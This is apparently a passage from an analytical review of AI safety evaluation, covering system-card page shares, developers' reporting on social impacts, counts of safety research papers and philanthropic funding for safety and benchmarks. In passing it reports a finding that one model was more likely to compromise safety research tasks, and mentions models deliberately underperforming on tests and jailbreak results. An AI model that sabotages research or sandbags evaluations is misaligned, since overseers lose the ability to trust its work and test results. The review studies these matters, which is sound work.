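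System cards from the second half of 2026 give a very different impression from the Index, at least by length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on September 1. Its main chapters divide as follows:

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and loss of control | 31 | 16% |
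| Hacking ability and safeguards against it | 14 | 7% |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 | 9% |
| Safety of agents | 13 | 7% |
| Alignment | 49 | 26% |
| Model welfare | 27 | 14% |
| Capabilities | 40 | 21% |

The first five rows add up to 125 pages, about three times as many as the capability chapter. If "safety" excluded dangerous-capability evaluations, about 39 pages would count as capability instead, and the totals would be nearly equal, with 86 pages for safety and 79 for capability.

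This card has about three times as many pages on safety as on capability, but its headings include about four times as many named tests of capability. About 35 tests appear in the headings of the capability chapter, including three versions of SWE-bench. Only nine appear in the headings of the five safety chapters, among them BBQ, MASK and ExploitBench, a hacking test. Most of the other safety headings describe a subject, such as "Suicide and self-harm" or "Malicious computer use".

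Safety results can take more space to report than capability results. Sections on five coding benchmarks begin on a single page, while the section on BBQ runs to about three pages. Readers who already know a coding test need little explanation of its score, but to interpret the score on a private safety test they need a description of the prompts, the grading and the conditions. Neither the number of pages nor the number of named tests measures how much work the testing took.

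The same headings show how quickly the Index's lists are going out of date. BBQ is the only one of the nine responsible AI benchmarks among them. On the capability side, ARC-AGI and the difficult general test Humanity's Last Exam remain, but SWE-bench Verified, GPQA and AIME do not appear. The headings in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* show a similar change. WMDP is still there, but the two hacking tests listed are CyberGym and HackerBench, not Cybench. Anyone repeating the Index's exercise in 2027 with the same 18 benchmarks could find that reporting fell in both categories mostly because companies had replaced old tests.

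OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, relies heavily on the company's own tests. The parts on harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection contain about ten groups of tests, covering subjects such as teenage users, images and long conversations. OpenAI built nearly all of them; the exception comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack. OpenAI also dropped two earlier tests of prompt injection because recent models scored close to the maximum on them. Retiring such tests makes sense, but it leaves readers without a continuous series of scores for following progress over time.

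A page count of this card would overstate the share of OpenAI's reporting that concerns safety, because the company announced its main capability scores on a separate launch page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Anthropic put its own ExploitBench results in the chapter on hacking risks, so a count based on how companies present their results could class the same test as a capability benchmark for OpenAI and a safety benchmark for Anthropic.

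Capability scores may also be less comparable than the Index implies. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed an earlier Anthropic system card alongside others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on internal testing software or very large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

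Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented bad news. The British government's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions of the model to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card but, in Simula's view, put it under a reassuring headline. Anthropic would still get full credit for the result in a count of reported tests.

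### How developers report social impacts

The Index checked seven models against short lists of benchmarks. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards from outside groups. They searched between July and October 2025 and accepted any evaluation, including private ones, on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

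This is a different part of safety from weapons or loss of control. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint testing reports from organisations such as the British institute, but left them out because they dealt with subjects like biosecurity. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, and not whether the evaluation was any good:

- 0 means that the report has nothing on the subject;
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for it;
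- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method;
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the result.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting is sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluations are broader and more rigorous.

The comparison is harsher on developers than it first appears. Each release report got a score for all seven subjects, so a developer who published nothing about privacy got a zero. An outside paper about bias did not get a zero for leaving out privacy. It entered the data only under the subjects it covered. The zeros can be removed with the study's own figures:

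1. The developers' average covers 1,522 scores.
2. In 873 cases, a release report had nothing on a subject and scored zero.
3. The total of all 1,522 scores is about 1,172 points (1,522 × 0.77).
4. Dividing 1,172 by the other 649 scores gives about 1.8.

When developers report on a subject, they average about 1.8, compared with 2.64 for outsiders. More than half of the original gap comes from subjects that developers left out, and the rest from thinner reporting on those they covered. A company could fix an omission by adding a paragraph, but fixing thin reporting may require better evaluations.

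The omissions vary a lot by subject:

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions | 92% | 0 |

Outside work partly fills the gaps on bias and unequal performance. It can't do so for working conditions, because only developers know whom they employed to label data and what they paid them, and 92 percent of their reports included none of that information.

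The study also ranks companies differently from the Index. Google has no ticks in the Index's responsible AI table but averages 1.30 in the study, the highest of any company. Anthropic has the most ticks in the Index but averages 0.51. This is partly because Reuel and colleagues averaged over many models, some of them several years old, and included subjects such as environmental cost, on which Anthropic scored zero. Any single ranking of companies by responsibility would therefore depend heavily on which subjects it included.

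Reuel and colleagues found that reporting has declined over time, especially on bias and environmental cost. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. The average bias score across all developers fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, based on only four models, to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 the next quarter. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, despite a temporary rise in 2024.

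### Why developers leave results out

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others gave more specific reasons.

Sensitive content gets the most attention because a chatbot that produces hate speech can embarrass its maker, and because people know roughly how to measure it. Bias is harder to define outside a particular use, and one interviewee said that companies downplay it in the current political climate. Another said that companies publish nothing about the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they don't want to look bad. Good methods are scarce for privacy and working conditions. Interviewees also mentioned a lack of staff.

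More money for benchmarks would help with only some of these problems. Funders could pay for better privacy tests, but a company that avoids publishing its emissions already knows how to calculate them. Developers reported their environmental impact much more often a few years ago, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why they later stopped. Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't establish how common each motive is, but they give reason to doubt that a missing result always means there was no test.

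### What public evaluation platforms test

Many people compare models on websites that test them independently or collect results. The 2026 Index names Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena as influential examples. Stanford HAI found that the vast majority of these platforms' evaluations concerned reasoning, coding, mathematics or tasks involving images and other media, and few concerned responsible AI. It gave no count, so the share that concerned safety can't be calculated from this finding.

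Stanford HAI attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of measuring fairness in general, since a score designed for a hiring tool may be meaningless in a hospital. It acknowledges that this explanation is weaker for jailbreaks and refusals, which testers can measure in much the same way for any chatbot.

There are exceptions on the platforms themselves. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. Stanford HAI treats factual accuracy as part of responsible AI, though a narrower definition of safety would leave it out. Dedicated safety rankings also exist, such as HELM Safety and AILuminate. On AILuminate, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use, but all the models tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them.

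Outside testing of responsible AI is not especially rare. Reuel and colleagues collected 2,719 outside results on social impacts alone, about half on sensitive content. But these results were spread across more than 200 papers and leaderboards, and many concerned older models. Someone choosing between two new models can find their coding scores on one page, but would have to search much harder to learn which is more biased or easier to jailbreak.

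## Safety's share of AI research papers

Several groups have estimated what share of AI research papers concern safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, put safety at 2 percent of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Stanford HAI found that about 8 percent of papers at four general AI conferences in 2025 concerned responsible AI, roughly the same as in 2019. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a project described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), found that safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

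| | ETO | Stanford HAI | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | About 1.8 million AI articles in English, 2019 to 2024 | Papers at six conferences, 2019 to 2025 | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
| Subject | Safety, broadly defined to include bias and explainability | Responsible AI, including fairness and privacy | Safety of advanced models |
| Labelling method | Classifier trained on rough labels | Keywords | Language model reading titles and abstracts |
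| Latest share | About 3% | About 8% (general conferences, 2025) | 8.3% (2026) |

### How ETO trained its classifier

ETO's staff couldn't read more than a million articles, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to imitate their judgement. ETO's *Documentation* and its published definition describe the process:

1. Staff wrote a definition. ETO counts research that focuses on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use.
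2. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to safety or not.
3. They wrote 83 rules that a computer could apply to any article. Most of the rules look for certain keywords, phrases or publication years. Another 14 check whether the wording resembles that of a particular group of articles.
4. Software combined the results of the rules into a rough label for each article in a larger set, which included 15,000 articles that staff had not labelled.
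5. ETO trained the classifier on the rough labels and tested it against labels from staff.
6. ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly works on all subjects.

Rough labels contain mistakes, but the rules can produce thousands of them in the time it takes a person to label a few articles.

Even people found the definition hard to apply. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first label only 75 percent of the time. In the final test, staff judged that 73 percent of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and the classifier found 80 percent of the articles that staff considered relevant.

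The classifier may be more or less accurate on the full database than on the test articles. ETO's published scores imply that about 31 percent of the test articles were about safety, compared with roughly 3 percent of AI articles in general. Because safety articles are so rare, wrongly flagging just 1 percent of 1.8 million articles would add about 18,000 to the count, or nearly a third of ETO's current total. But ETO chose many of the test articles because they looked related to safety, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary AI papers. ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces some false positives and describes all its safety figures as estimates.

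### What ETO counts as safety research

ETO made its definition broad on purpose. It includes:

- robustness to unusual or malicious inputs;
- explainability and unwanted bias;
- alignment with human values and intentions;
- monitoring, control and testing of AI systems in the settings where people use them;
- training for users and developers, and research on how people and AI systems work together.

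The definition leaves out most research on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, and surveys of AI researchers. It also excludes research that uses AI against existing dangers outside AI, such as network intrusions. Indirect effects don't count either, so ETO would leave out an article on how widespread AI might destabilise certain governments.

ETO's guidelines also make staff less likely to count an article that presents better benchmark scores as key evidence of its value. This helps keep out general capability research, since ETO doesn't regard a more accurate or efficient model as a safety advance in itself. But it could also exclude safety work, such as a paper on a jailbreak defence that halves the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark. Staff could accept that paper because of its subject or reject it because it relies on a benchmark,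 so ETO's count may miss some of the research that uses the safety benchmarks in the catalogues.

### ETO's latest figures

ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard, now covers 2019 to 2024. Its country tables can be used to work out the worldwide totals:

1. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which is 21 percent of the total. Dividing 11,829 by 0.21 gives about 56,000 safety articles.
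2. ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, which is 25 percent of the total. Dividing 459,932 by 0.25 gives about 1.84 million AI articles.
3. Dividing 56,000 by 1.84 million gives a safety share of about 3 percent.

Because ETO rounds its percentages, the exact share could be from about 2.9 to 3.2 percent. That is near the top of the 1 to 3 percent range that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2023.

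The rise from 2 percent to 3 percent is smaller than it looks. ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *The state of global AI research* put the number of AI articles at about 1.2 million. Safety's share was therefore about 2.5 percent, which ETO reported as 2 percent.

Each of these shares combines six years, which hides growth within the period. Between 2017 and 2022, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315 percent and the number of AI articles by 121 percent, so safety's share nearly doubled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update covering 2018 to 2023, again put the share at about 2 percent and explained that AI research as a whole was growing too, though safety research grew much faster, at least from 2017 to 2022.

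Safety also has a larger share of citations than of articles. In the first edition, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety's share of citations was about 5 percent.

The current tables show large differences between countries:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles |
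|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

In all five countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. The figures for China are especially uncertain because ETO omits articles published only in Chinese.

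### Why the American portion fell from 40 to 21 percent

In ETO's first edition, 40 percent of safety articles had an American author. The figure was 30 percent in the second edition and is now 21 percent. One reason is that research grew faster elsewhere, as the table shows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of American articles should still have gone up:

| Period | Safety articles | American portion | Articles with an American author |
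|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

The latest period replaces 2017 and 2018 with 2023 and 2024, when there was more safety research. American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. If ETO had counted the same way throughout, the latest American total would be well above 12,000, so changes in the data must account for a large part of the fall.

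ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the most likely cause. ETO built a new system for matching authors to institutions and countries, and warned that the corrections had lowered some publication counts. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the current pages use the new information. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7 percent of its publications. It found the loss was fairly even across regions, so the change probably had little effect on the American portion.

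Missing country data also keeps the 21 percent low. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to about 31,800, which leaves at least 24,000 safety articles without an author from any of them. Japan, in tenth place, has only 931, so it would take 26 more countries publishing as much as Japan to account for the rest. Many of these articles probably have no country on record, so they count towards the worldwide total but not towards any country's share.

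Stanford HAI reports an even more abrupt shift. Its count of American responsible AI papers halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while its Chinese count rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. Still, a real halving of American output would be surprising in a year when the worldwide total grew by 19 percent. Neither dataset is good evidence that Americans are losing interest in safety.

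### Stanford HAI's keyword count

Stanford HAI used a keyword search to count responsible AI papers at six conferences. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI cover AI in general, while AIES and FAccT specialise in ethics and fairness. The search found 1,521 responsible AI papers in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024 and 329 in 2019. They made up between 7.6 and 8 percent of papers at each general conference in 2025, and more than half at the two specialist ones.

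Of the 1,521 papers, 641 came under "security and safety". The others concerned fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, or privacy and data governance, and some belonged to more than one group. If the proportion was the same at the general conferences, about 3.4 percent of their papers concerned security or safety.

Even this narrower group could include a lot of unrelated work. In Stanford HAI's appendix, the keywords for security include "safety" and "red teaming" but also "attacks", "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". A paper on spotting stolen credit cards could match, although ETO's definition would exclude it. The transparency list includes "causality", which many papers mention for reasons unrelated to responsible AI.

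The published keywords don't include alignment, jailbreaks or deception, which are central subjects in current safety research. The search could find a paper on one of these only if the paper also used a listed term, such as "safety". It may therefore have missed a larger share of safety papers as researchers took up new subjects and vocabulary.

Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences as flat since 2019, but the share at AAAI fell from about 13 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by 38 percent in 2025, according to the Tracker, so a subject whose papers increased by 19 percent would have made up a smaller share of the total there.

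### The Tracker's language model

The Tracker used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the main NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the risks of advanced models and of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
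- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

Only the first class counts as safety, so a paper on racial bias in hiring software is excluded, though ETO and Stanford HAI would both include it.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
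| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The Tracker calls this a 25-fold increase in safety's share, but the 2019 starting point is only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the increase would be half as large. The growth since 2023 is much more certain because it involves hundreds of papers. The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 figure much, since the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

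A language model can identify a safety paper that uses none of the expected keywords, but some papers are hard to classify. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is the largest safety subject in the Tracker, with 657 papers, while the closely related subject of explainability belongs to a different class. Moving a few hundred papers between the two classes would change the result considerably. The Tracker publishes the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but its summary gives no error rate comparable to ETO's.

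*Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines where researchers publish work on racial harm, also found that the share of safety papers at ten conferences rose, from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. These figures are close to the Tracker's 0.7 and 6.1 percent for the same years.

Testing makes up a fairly small part of this research. Of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 286 are mainly about red-teaming and 55 are mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations. Papers on other subjects, such as safeguards, may also include tests.

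### Why two counts near 8 percent don't confirm each other

Stanford HAI's 8 percent and the Tracker's 8.3 percent may look like two independent measurements of the same thing, especially since both include ICML and ICLR. But they are for different years and measure different subjects:

| Subject | ETO | Stanford HAI | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Included | Included | Separate class |
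| Explainability | Included | Included | Separate class, though interpretability counts |
| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Included | Not a listed safety subject |
| Using AI to detect fraud or intrusions | Excluded | Among the keywords | Not a listed safety subject |
| Alignment | Included | No keyword of its own | Included |

In 2019, the Tracker found nine safety papers at its three conferences. If 8 percent of the papers at those conferences concerned responsible AI that year, as Stanford HAI's flat trend implies, there were about 216 of them, so at least 207 were about something the Tracker doesn't count as safety.

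The trends are also hard to reconcile. The Tracker's safety share rose by almost six percentage points between 2019 and 2025. If Stanford HAI's search had picked up all those papers, its total could have stayed near 8 percent only if everything else in responsible AI had fallen to about 2 percent. But *Whose Safety?* found that AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of papers at its ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, while safety and ethics together rose from about 5 to about 12 percent. These were not the same ten conferences or exactly the same definitions, but the more likely explanation is that Stanford HAI's keywords miss much of the newer safety research, which makes its flat trend weak evidence that safety's share has not grown.

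*Whose Safety?* probably involves little double counting, because few papers cover both safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used more than 200 keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9 percent both. A combined count could therefore be about twice as large as a count of either subject alone.

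The gap between ETO's 3 percent and the Tracker's 8.3 percent is also misleading, because most of it comes from the difference in years. From 2019 to 2024, the Tracker counted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 percent, which is below ETO's share for the same period. ETO's definition is broader, but its collection includes much applied research. Roughly 10 percent of its AI articles, for example, concern medicine. The Tracker covers three influential but unusual conferences, which accepted less than 2 percent as many papers as ETO's collection contains.

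### Research that the counts miss

None of the three counts includes research that companies keep private. ETO warns that commercial and military researchers may never publish their work or even write it up. This affects both capability and safety research, and companies have commercial reasons to hide how they improve their models. Safety's share of all research could therefore be higher or lower than its share of papers.

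The two conference counts also leave out reports, preprints and workshop papers. The Tracker acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears in these forms or as blog posts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, is in neither count. The counts also omit work that hasn't been peer reviewed, such as many of the agent benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue.

ETO's collection is wider and includes preprints and working papers. But it draws on scholarly databases, so it would normally miss posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers publish. ETO also takes time to add new articles and warns that the latest two years may be substantially incomplete. Because safety research is growing faster than AI research as a whole, missing recent articles would make safety's share look slightly too small.

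Some active areas of safety research hardly appear at conferences. The Tracker lists only nine papers on control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to get around its safeguards. It lists five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the problem, and three on biological risk. The Tracker gives each paper only one main subject, so some related work may be listed under other subjects. But the low numbers probably have more to do with where researchers publish than with how much research they do.

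### Who writes the safety papers

The Tracker also searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text, or about 16 percent, had a link to something on the list. In 2019, five out of nine did.

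The Tracker says that the organisations' share is "slightly shrinking", but its totals suggest a much sharper fall. About 600 safety papers from all years are linked to the organisations. Excluding 2026, the figure is about 450 out of roughly 1,330, or 34 percent, which is more than twice the 2026 share. The Tracker estimates that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only a percentage point or two.

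The list includes leading AI companies as well as small charities. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Most of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences therefore have no identified link to either the leading companies or the specialist safety groups. Adding up the staff or budgets of those organisations would leave out most of the people who write safety papers.

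Some of these outside authors may be longtime machine learning researchers whose subjects now count as safety. Others may have moved into safety because it became important or fashionable. The Tracker didn't measure how much each paper contributes to reducing serious risks, and it acknowledges that some papers cover narrow subjects only vaguely connected to those risks. The number of papers has clearly grown, but useful safety research may not have grown as fast.

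Few of the papers acknowledge money from philanthropists who specialise in AI safety. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5 percent of those with available text. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

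## Philanthropic funding for safety and for evaluations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the philanthropic funder that safety papers acknowledge most often. It gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropic donor on the most detailed public list, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a website through which donors fund safety projects, updates the list regularly and warns that many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

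### What the bulletin counts

The edition of November 1, 2026 gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's upper limit for all its causes |
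| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Funder's forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Published grants, extended to a full year |
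| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | about 10 | Estimate from a pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Published donations, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Estimate from its predecessor's remaining money |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1,850 million for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total.

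The 2025 column is much more certain than the 2026 column. About 81 percent of it comes from grants or awards that the funders have published, and most of the rest comes from Longview and Macroscopic. For 2026, published grants and recommendations came to about $367 million by the start of November, or 20 percent of the expected total. The share is low partly because the year wasn't over and funders take time to publish grants, but much of the 2026 column still consists of plans.

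The compiler's guesses can also change a lot. The lifetime total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months, so for a July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the compiler doubled the increase to get about $350 million for 2026. The November figure is $200 million, and the difference of roughly $150 million is larger than the expected giving of either Macroscopic or Astralis.

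Some rows include more than AI safety grants. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes. Astralis said it planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026. This may mean raising the money rather than granting it, since its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027. The bulletin also leaves out most government grants and the safety work that companies do themselves.

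### Coefficient Giving's own totals

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for 2025. It says that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

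The compiler got $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, $324 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks more generally. Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI. But the public lists also omit some AI grants, as Manifund points out, since the funder's own figure of $351 million is higher than the AI fund's listed total. The $351 million is probably the better figure for technical work. Its description doesn't mention AI policy, so the total for all AI grants could be higher.

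Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Citing this total as AI safety funding would overstate the 2025 figure for AI safety almost threefold.

The 2026 figure depends heavily on whether it counts commitments or published grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but its two public lists showed only $287 million for 2026 when Manifund checked them in the autumn. The lists did not include Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

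Many commitments also cover several years of work. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, is due to receive $68 million over three. These commitments total more than $138 million, but only about $58 million a year if the payments are spread evenly. Comparing commitments made in 2026 with a company's spending that year would therefore overstate philanthropic spending relative to the company's.

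### How regranting counts money twice

When one funder gives money to another that regrants it, both report it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. Any of this money that BlueDot regranted is in both Coefficient Giving's row for 2025 and BlueDot's row for 2026.

Manifund gives enough detail to estimate the size of the problem in the 2026 column:

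1. The compiler estimates, from BlueDot's published grants so far, that it will give $11 million in 2026. At most, all of it came from Coefficient Giving.
2. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund by November 1, and both report it.
3. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. This money is in both rows.
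4. These cases add up to at most $17 million, or less than 1 percent of $1,850 million.

There may be other overlaps, especially at Longview, which mainly advises donors on where to give. But the known cases support the compiler's view that repetition doesn't change the overall picture. It matters more for small funders, since the $2.8 million in the second case is 39 percent of what Manifund reports for the year so far.

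Some of the thirteen rows also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is also funding 46 percent of SFF's main 2026 round and contributing to Lightcone Commons. No money is counted twice, but one donor's change of mind could affect several rows.

Double counting is a bigger risk for someone who adds up recipients' announcements or merges databases. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to one research group from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, all three of which are already in the bulletin. A careless search could also find a single $1.7 million grant to the Center for Open Science three times. Open Philanthropy lists it, and so does Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* (2024), because Good Ventures funds many of Open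 Philanthropy's grants. Wu (2024), in *Benchmark*, announced the same award from Old Dominion University, one of three universities that share it with the Center.

### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

None of these totals separates evaluations from other safety work. The clearest evidence of funding for evaluations comes from requests for proposals in which the funder asked specifically for tests.

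In November 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that would measure how close AI agents were to doing important work in the real world. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform people at almost everything or have only a modest effect. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks couldn't settle the question:

- Most tested chatbots on self-contained questions and not on open-ended tasks.
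- Some of the few agent benchmarks used text adventures or video games, whose connection to real work is debatable.
- Most of the others used simple tasks, such as finding a piece of information on a website. An agent could do all of them perfectly and still be far from replacing a professional.

The funder wanted tests that measured what they were meant to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. It wanted the hardest tasks to be consequential, normally taking a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, because a benchmark on which scores jump from almost nothing to near-perfect gives little warning. Grants were to range from $0.3 million to $3 million and last six months to two years.

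Open Philanthropy's call also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as HarmBench, and tests of alignment, values, ethics or fairness. HarmBench is one of the nine responsible AI benchmarks that Stanford HAI looked for in developers' reports, and tests of bias and jailbreaks make up much of Yu and colleagues' catalogue. A catalogue of safety benchmarks and a list of grants from this call would therefore describe largely different work, though people could cite either as a measure of safety testing.

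Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million in grants. It closed a companion call, for other research on the likely effects of language models, after awarding only $2 million.

### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

By early 2025 government testers had used some of the new benchmarks on unreleased models, but the funder was still dissatisfied. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced a second call, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. The main reason was that companies and governments had begun to rely on "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take precautions, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These commitments are of little use without evaluations that can show when a model has reached that level.

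Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave three reasons why evaluations weren't ready for this role. The first was that existing tests of dangerous capabilities were too easy or too indirect. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of five categories. Cybench measured skills that come before catastrophic hacking ability, but didn't test whether a model could find the most valuable unknown flaws in software. A poor score on such a test can help rule out a danger, but a high score doesn't establish that the danger is real. The funder wanted tests hard enough to do both, with tasks that would take world-class experts days.

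Second, the science was immature. Testers could measure a model's current performance but couldn't predict how much new tools or further training would improve it. They also had trouble telling whether a model was deliberately underperforming. Third, outside testers had too little access to models, and tighter security would probably reduce it further. The funder asked for methods that would let a developer prove a test result without handing over the model.

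The new benchmarks had to measure capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The funder listed AI research, hacking, adapting to unfamiliar adversaries, and undermining human oversight, and would consider others if applicants could explain the danger. It preferred tests of hacking to tests of general coding. The 2023 call had no such preference, so a benchmark of ordinary office work would have had a much better chance then.

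### The AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the calls of 2026

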